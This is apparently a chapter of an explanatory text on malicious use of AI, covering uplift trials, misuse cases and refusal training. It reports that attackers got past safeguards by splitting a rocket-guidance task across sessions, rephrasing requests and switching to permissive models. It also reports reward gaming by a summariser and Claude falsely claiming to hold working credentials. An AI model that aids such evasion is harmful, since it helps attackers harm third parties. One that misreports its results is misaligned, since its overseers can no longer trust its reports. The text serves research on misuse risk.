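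A would-be poisoner with 40,000 candidate molecules would still have to evaluate them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, finds that generating a molecule costs a negligible amount compared with evaluating it, and that almost all of a project's expense lies in the physics and chemistry done afterwards. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough of them. If existing weapons are lethal enough and the difficulty lies in making them, a list of new ones provides little uplift. That is an objection to premise 3, but the experiment is still a very direct test of premise 2, because a legitimate company took a working commercial tool, changed what it rewarded, and had results by the next morning.

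### Goals that are hard to score

In both cases, someone could express the goal as a number. Needing a numerical score is a real restriction, because the algorithm optimizes that score even when it differs from what the trainer wants.

When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, they wanted good summaries but rewarded something easier to measure. They told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. The trained model became what they call a "smart copier", taking whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96 percent to 4 on the Reddit posts. The researchers suspect that hurried labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

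A malicious trainer has the same difficulty, to a degree that depends on the crime. Software attacks are easy to score, because a computer can check thousands of times an hour whether a program has broken into a test machine. Someone training a model to deceive people could pay raters to say which messages they believed, or count the victims who sent money. A biological weapon is much harder to score. Doing it properly would take a laboratory and a lot of time, and a quick computer prediction would risk the kind of errors that may be among the 40,000 molecules. "Any goal" in premise 2 should therefore be "any goal that someone can score". That excludes some of the worst harms for now, although better simulations would make them easier to score.

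### Written principles in place of raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have found ways to use fewer. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, called the "constitution". The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. An AI system then compares answers by the same principles, and its preferences provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

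*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) acknowledges that its method, like most methods for controlling what AI does, is dual-use. Each step from prompting to human feedback to written principles makes it easier to train a model that behaves as its creators intend, and therefore easier to train "pernicious systems". The paper describes the first stage, in which the model learns from its own revised answers, as particularly accessible because the developer doesn't need to get reinforcement learning working on a large model.

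In the follow-up study *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic tested how far the behaviour depends on the text of the principles. Principles aimed at particular bad traits produced a reward model that discouraged those traits. Anthropic also tried replacing the whole list with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. Changing the goal therefore means rewriting a page, whereas Ziegler and colleagues would have had to collect thousands of new judgements. Neither paper used harmful principles, so it is an inference that the method would work with a malicious constitution. It would also need an AI judge that applies such principles, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might not do so.

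*Constitutional AI* raises the further problem that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have hardly observed. That concern is about honest developers, but it applies more strongly to dishonest ones. In 2019 human labellers saw what the model was writing and could have stopped it if they had been given a way to halt training. A group that trained a model for fraud with human feedback would have to hire people to read the output, any of whom might go to the police, but a group that used an AI judge would not need those people.

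### A censor's tools

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument to alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make models behave as intended, which they call "purpose-agnostic tools". The usual definition of alignment refers to human intentions and values without specifying whose, so a method that reliably keeps a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also be used to keep it from discussing a massacre. They worry that these methods will be misused for censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it.

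Developers can control a model's output by filtering the pre-training data, shaping the model's behaviour in post-training, or adding controls while it runs, such as hidden instructions and classifiers that block certain answers. Ball and Hackemann compare what a censor would need for each.

| | Filtering pre-training data | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the pre-training process | the model's weights | the running system |
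| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

The easiest controls to apply also change the model least. A hidden instruction takes a minute to write and leaves the model's knowledge intact, while a model trained on data that omits an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later.

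Training data, post-training and run-time controls have all been used to restrict what models say about politics. The examples here come mostly from China, where rules issued in 2023 require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies filter problematic material out of their training data, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. For post-training, the regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. At run time, *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

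Censorship can also affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Western models have shown signs of self-censorship when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese government controls have shaped much of the available text in that script.

Private owners have the same tools. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with. The changes apparently came through Grok's hidden instructions, and some of them, including one to be more "politically incorrect", also led it to praise Hitler. That episode counts against the idea that a model will follow whatever goal its owner sets, because a line of instruction was enough to change Grok's behavior but not to control it precisely.

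Censors can also ban foreign models outright, as China has done, but a ban is obvious to everyone it affects, while a user whose chatbot gives a smooth, incomplete answer may never know that anything is missing. Societies disagree about where free speech ends, so what one country considers censorship, another may consider protection from hate speech. Ball and Hackemann therefore count as misuse only what violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. Even so, some of these cases do not fit neatly into a definition of malicious use that requires an intention to do harm, since an official who suppresses criticism may sincerely believe it keeps the peace.

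The people misusing the machinery here are its owners, or governments that can give the owners orders. Premise 4, that the developer is well placed to prevent misuse, doesn't help when the developer is responsible for the misuse. Ball and Hackemann instead suggest outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and competition between models, so that a user who distrusts one can try another. They still want alignment research to continue, because without it criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily.

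### Making a model and altering one

Very few people can use this machinery from the beginning, as a rough calculation shows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

$$C \approx 6\,W\,T$$

arithmetic operations, where $W$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of pieces of text the model reads. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text, which is large but well short of the frontier. It needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would be busy for roughly 500 years, so developers use thousands of chips at once, along with engineers who can keep them all working together. A criminal gang has neither. States and large companies do, so training from scratch resembles uranium enrichment in how few could misuse it.

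Fine-tuning a finished model on ten thousand examples of a thousand pieces of text each, or 10 million pieces in all, would take about three hours on that one chip by the same formula. In practice a model of this size needs several chips to hold it during training, but fine-tuning still takes more than a million times less computation than training the model from scratch. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers kept reducing the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. One method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. On GPT-3, a large model from 2020, it reduced the number of weights to train by a factor of about 10,000 with little apparent loss of performance. Combined with storing the weights less precisely, it cut the memory needed about 15-fold.

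The low price applies to redirecting abilities a model already has. Teaching it something difficult by reinforcement learning costs far more than the formula suggests, because the model has to write every answer before anyone can score it. Ziegler and colleagues used two million rounds just to change the style or summaries of a small model. So a group with a modest budget can remove a model's refusals much more easily than it can improve the model's hacking ability, and the result depends mostly on how capable the model was when the group obtained it. The group also needs either weights it can alter, usually those of an open-weight model, or outputs from a stronger model to copy by distillation.

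### Chips as dual-use goods

Chips are dual-use in the older sense of having both civilian and military uses, since the same processors can train a model to read X-rays or to pick out targets. Governments can trace chips more easily than data or finished models. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses chip exports, has progressively restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes.

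The restrictions had a large gap. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore use the same chip over the internet in a data centre abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

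A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that limit, by their published speed. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

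The same rule removed a control on models themselves. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight dual-use AI models" to the list of controlled exports. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally rescinded most of it, including the entry for weights. US export policy therefore controls the hardware used to train a model more tightly than the finished model.

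The rule is a blunt defence against malicious use because it sorts customers by where they are headquartered. A Chinese hospital group and a supplier to the Chinese army face the same licence requirement, while an American fraudster faces none. The rule may well slow a rival state that wants to train its own frontier models, but it can do little about people who alter existing models, because eight rented H100s, about 1 percent of the threshold, are enough for a good deal of fine-tuning.

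## Uplift: what a malicious user gains from a capable system

Premise 3 was that malicious users gain something from an AI system that they could not easily get elsewhere. Uplift is how much the system raises their chance of success above what other tools allow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists those tools as open-source documents, search engines and commodity software. A model that repeats what a user could find with a search engine in ten minutes provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

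Researchers can assess how dangerous a model is by giving it an automated test, asking experts to play the part of attackers, or running a trial in which only some participants have the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes trials as the direct measure of uplift, since they have a comparison group. A trial can also find that people do worse with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

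Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, uses "uplift" more loosely, to mean how much more harm someone does with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. This definition includes the harm from additional attacks, which the chance of success doesn't measure. Suppose a hacker breaks into three of every ten targets and has time to try ten a month. If AI lets the same hacker try a hundred, the chance of success per target stays the same, but the number of victims rises from 3 to 30 a month.

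### Why correct answers can add little

Suppose that an attack with a biological weapon has three stages, one of which is knowing what to do, and that an attacker must succeed at all of them. A model that answers every question correctly raises the chance of success at that stage to 1, but it doesn't change the chances at the other two.

| | Knowing what to do | Getting materials | Laboratory work | Chance of success |
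|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker without the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Lone attacker with the model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| State programme without the model | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77% |
| State programme with the model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |

The lone attacker's uplift is half a percentage point, even though the model is perfect. The state programme's relative gain is only a twentieth, because it already employed people who knew most of the answers. But its absolute gain is four percentage points, about eight times the lone attacker's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the same argument in words and recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user. It adds that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

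The example assumes that the model helps only with knowledge. If it could also explain from a photograph why an experiment failed, it might raise the lone attacker's chance at the laboratory stage from 0.1 to 0.3, and the overall chance to 3 percent. Only an experiment can settle whether models do this for beginners. Models don't supply the intention to do harm, and the volunteers in such experiments don't have it either, so a committed attacker might persist longer than a student paid by the hour.

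### Novices in a laboratory

The largest such experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a harmless kind used in gene therapy. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

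The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added for the last weeks. They ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous biology questions.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the group with models to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

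The smaller outcomes mostly favoured the group with models. In the cell task, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight than the result they had committed to in advance.

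This was a much weaker result than test scores had suggested. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from doing something by hand. The trial offers some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many participants also made poor use of the models. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded a picture, though people who used the models more did no better at the cell task.

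Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, where a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice was part of the barrier, better models will lower it. But in October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found models better at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

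Scientists at SecureBio also doubt that inexperience protects anyone. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports both sides of this dispute. More than half of the novices without AI kept their cells alive, far more than Active Site had expected, but hardly anyone went on to produce a virus. The participants also faced an easier task than an attacker would, because Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the separate tasks into one project.

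### Novices at a computer

A second trial used models of the same generation but involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each under one of the two conditions.

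The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two were compared, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

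Models of the same generation thus made novices about four times as accurate at answering biology questions but made no measurable difference to whether they could build a virus. The invented example shows the same pattern, with a large gain at one stage nearly disappearing in the final result. The trials are not perfectly comparable, since accuracy and completion are different measures, but the contrast is a strong reason not to infer uplift from a test score.

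Planning an attack lies somewhere between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people with little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the team could confirm a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

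Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier RAND trial, which used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between teams with and without them. The radiological result therefore suggests a change, but the evidence is limited because the experts graded written plans and nobody tried to carry them out.

### Breaking into computers

A computer attack needs no laboratory and almost no materials, so a model that can explain how to carry one out can often do so itself. The first big trial did not find much larger uplift for computer attacks, although we would expect it if the invented example is a fair guide.

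*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the other half none. Participants attempted three chains of challenges, each resembling a complete attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

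Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI gave beginners some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to carry on. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

RAND published these results in May 2026 and had surpassed them by June. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. This tool, which lets Claude run commands on a computer by itself, solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a program hung. In one case, though, a model used progress that a different model had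 left behind.

The follow-up had no human participants, but its results can be compared with those of the original trial. People given 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder challenges, while anyone who could install a 2026 agent could solve them all. For these particular challenges, uplift had risen from roughly zero to nearly its maximum in less than a year. The models were better, and they now acted by themselves instead of advising a person who had to type the commands. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, but an attacker benefits from both.

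The newest trial tested people working with an agent against a more realistic target. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). One member of each pair, chosen at random, had Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers picked partly because it seldom refused such work. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network.

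Everyone got a foothold on the outer, internet-facing layer. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without, an uplift of 50 percentage points. With so few people, a rough 95 percent interval, ignoring the pairing, runs from about 24 to 76 points, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. The same agent working alone found 22 weaknesses but never reached the internal systems. Someone without AI got the highest individual score in the trial, so expertise still mattered.

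It is unclear whether beginners or experts gain more. RAND's results weakly suggest that beginners do. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled ones did not do as well. Teams apparently chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a trial. Both findings could be right if AI helps beginners solve easy problems and experts solve hard ones.

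Government tests suggest that the best models' cyber capabilities are improving quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. It was the second model to complete the simulation, after Mythos Preview. No model had completed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, models released in December 2026 would handle tasks about ten times as long as models from August 2025 could, the generation that RAND's volunteers used.

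These exercises mostly lack defenders who notice an intrusion and respond. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, an effect that a test against a passive target leaves out.

### Hackers, spies and activists

Most evidence about malicious users comes from the companies whose models they use. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, and had used the model to carry out the attacks as well as to advise on them. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It also said that Claude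 sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so someone had to check.

A state's hackers could break into companies before they had Claude, so most of what this group gained was labour. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes people who started with much less. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist went after European political parties, media and think tanks, using Claude through access keys stolen from its customers. The activist targeted 42 organisations, got inside at least 14, and built a search engine filled with tens of millions of leaked records, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

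Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to take more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all of the work. A Russian espionage group had its agents monitor whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, but this group used automation to avoid much of that delay.

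Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It had no control group to test that judgement, and lone hackers with long lists of victims existed before AI. But the judgement is consistent with the RAND and *Beyond Automation* results, and these campaigns targeted real organisations with real defences.

None of the operations relied on a wholly new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. OpenAI drew a calmer conclusion from similar facts. It said in its October 2025 threat report that malicious users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The two companies disagree more about how much this matters than about what attackers do. Speed alone can matter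 a great deal, for example if a hacker goes from 3 victims a month to 30.

### Propaganda, fraud and weapons

More output does not always mean more harm. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of them attracted little visible attention. A Chinese app studio had much more success with dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 characters played by Claude held conversations with at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages once they had used up their quota. The difference is probably that propagandists could already produce more articles than anyone wanted to read, whereas romantic deception took hours of human work for each victim until AI could do much of it.

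A group developing weapons in northern Yemen also used Claude, in place of human engineers, to write guidance software for rockets. They split the task across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose of the work. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. They already had the hardware and some expertise, but Anthropic has no evidence that they ended up with a working weapon.

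### A blocked grant application

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research could help develop vaccines. But the application presented the work as civilian even though it was to be done at a military research institute, which led Anthropic to investigate.

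The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developers then set it to use other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

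The blocked request does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had allowed it. The scientists had training and an institute behind them, and they could turn to another model or write the application themselves. Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended any harm, so this may not be a case of malicious use. It is evidence that state-linked scientists doing risky research will go to some trouble to use American models, which suggests that they find the models useful, but it does not show how useful.

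Anthropic's other biology cases vary widely on that point. A researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with older, weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that help mainly clerical. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how poxviruses evade the immune system, and the draft included the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard any of this as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

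### What company reports leave out

All of these cases come from Anthropic, which sees only what it detects on its own systems. Its threat reports therefore omit attackers who never arouse suspicion and anyone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Anthropic also picked these cases because they were notable, so they are poor evidence of how common such misuse is. The attackers it caught may have been less careful than the ones it missed, in which case the reports understate what a competent person can do with AI. The reports may also overstate how much AI helps a typical criminal, whose case would not be notable enough to include. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

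In one case, outsiders could estimate the scale of the harm because it took place in public. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and sometimes children, for example by putting them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the picture as a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January, after several governments objected.

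Apps that digitally undress people in photographs had existed for years, so a determined harasser gained very little from Grok. But Grok made the tool readily available to many more people. On X, anyone could get such a picture by typing a sentence under somebody's photograph, and other users were already there to see it. Most of the people who did this would probably never have looked for a specialised app. A capability that gives each user little uplift can therefore still cause mass harm when a company offers it to millions of people with weak safeguards.

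### Must marginal risk be shown?

Sceptics argue that warnings about AI misuse tend to assume uplift instead of measuring it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open-weight models should have to show marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. The argument applies equally to models that a company keeps on its own servers. Anyone who warns of a threat would have to establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, then show what the model adds and how hard that addition is to defend against. Most of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined skipped some of these steps. Showing that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails, for instance, does little to prove marginal risk if criminals could already write them and the real obstacle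 is the spam filter.

This was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time, and part of it still applies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* likewise faults later studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing control groups.

For computer attacks, work from 2026 provides much of the evidence needed to show uplift. RAND's two studies and the trial by Yu and colleagues compare performance with and without AI, and documented break-ins show that people can do similar things outside a test. The main gap in the evidence is how much AI helps defenders at the same time. For fraud and sexualised images, AI adds harm mostly by increasing volume, as in the dating app and Grok cases.

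Sceptics have a stronger case in biology. The best trial found no significant uplift in the laboratory, the Amazon study could not confirm any for biological attack plans, and Anthropic's cases involve trained scientists who may have had no harmful purpose. However, the trial had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real effect.

Trials are also slow compared with model development. Active Site's volunteers finished in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, when most of the models they had used were out of date. RAND's researchers superseded their own first study after a month. A rule that nobody may act until a trial has shown marginal risk would therefore always rely on evidence about outdated models. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can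 leave people exposed. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A sceptic could object that hardly any technology would pass if its makers had to rule out harm.

How much this matters depends on how much laboratory uplift would raise the risk of actual outbreaks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Active Site's pooled estimate makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for mid-2025 models, but it does not cover 2026 models, which give better advice.

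## Safeguards inside the model: refusal training and withheld knowledge

A developer can try to reduce uplift by training a model to withhold dangerous answers or by building one that never learned them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes this as a choice between gating a capability and shaping it. Developers do both. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review of current practice, lists post-training and the filtering of pre-training data as the two model-level safeguards. The difference matters once someone gets past the refusals, because a gated model still has the answer and a shaped one has to get it from another source.

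### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a text about explosives as readily as one about bread. To change this, the developer writes a policy for each kind of sensitive request and turns it into training examples. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

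OpenAI attached the relevant policy to sensitive prompts and told a model to consult it before deciding whether to comply. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and another model with access to the policy filtered out the bad answers. OpenAI then trained the model on the rest with the policy deleted from the prompts, so that it had to learn to apply the policy from memory. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing when the policy required it and complying when it did not.

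Refusal training works well on openly malicious requests, but it makes the model's behaviour depend on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues twice asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance. The model answered in full when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused when the request began "Tell me how to".

### From refusals to partial answers

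OpenAI's replacement, which it calls safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the person asking. The model learns to choose between answering fully, answering only in general terms, and declining with an explanation and some safer alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score for safety, $s$, and one for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

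OpenAI multiplied the scores for helpfulness and safety, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. If OpenAI had added the scores, the detailed answer would have earned 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

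OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. Models previously had to consider whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is close to a test of uplift. For example, a model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but may not give a working procedure. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even information it would otherwise provide.

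Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5, which had this training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a newer and stronger model, which may explain some of the improvement.

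A fairer comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87 percent of the other's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent. On the biology prompts, automated graders found it about as safe as the other model and more helpful. The method therefore seems mainly to give honest users better answers, with a smaller gain in safety. OpenAI ran the study on its own models. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results provide little evidence of how well the training resists determined attackers.

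Other developers have taken a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported preferring more helpful answers that stayed within policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and tries to make it more constructive.

Safe completions partly avoid the problem of an attacker and a legitimate user sending identical requests. The model doesn't have to identify the attacker, because it gives both people an answer that should be harmless in either's hands. But this also withholds details from a hospital's software maintainer who needs them. The model also still has to determine how much detail is too much in each answer.

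### Why the knowledge stays

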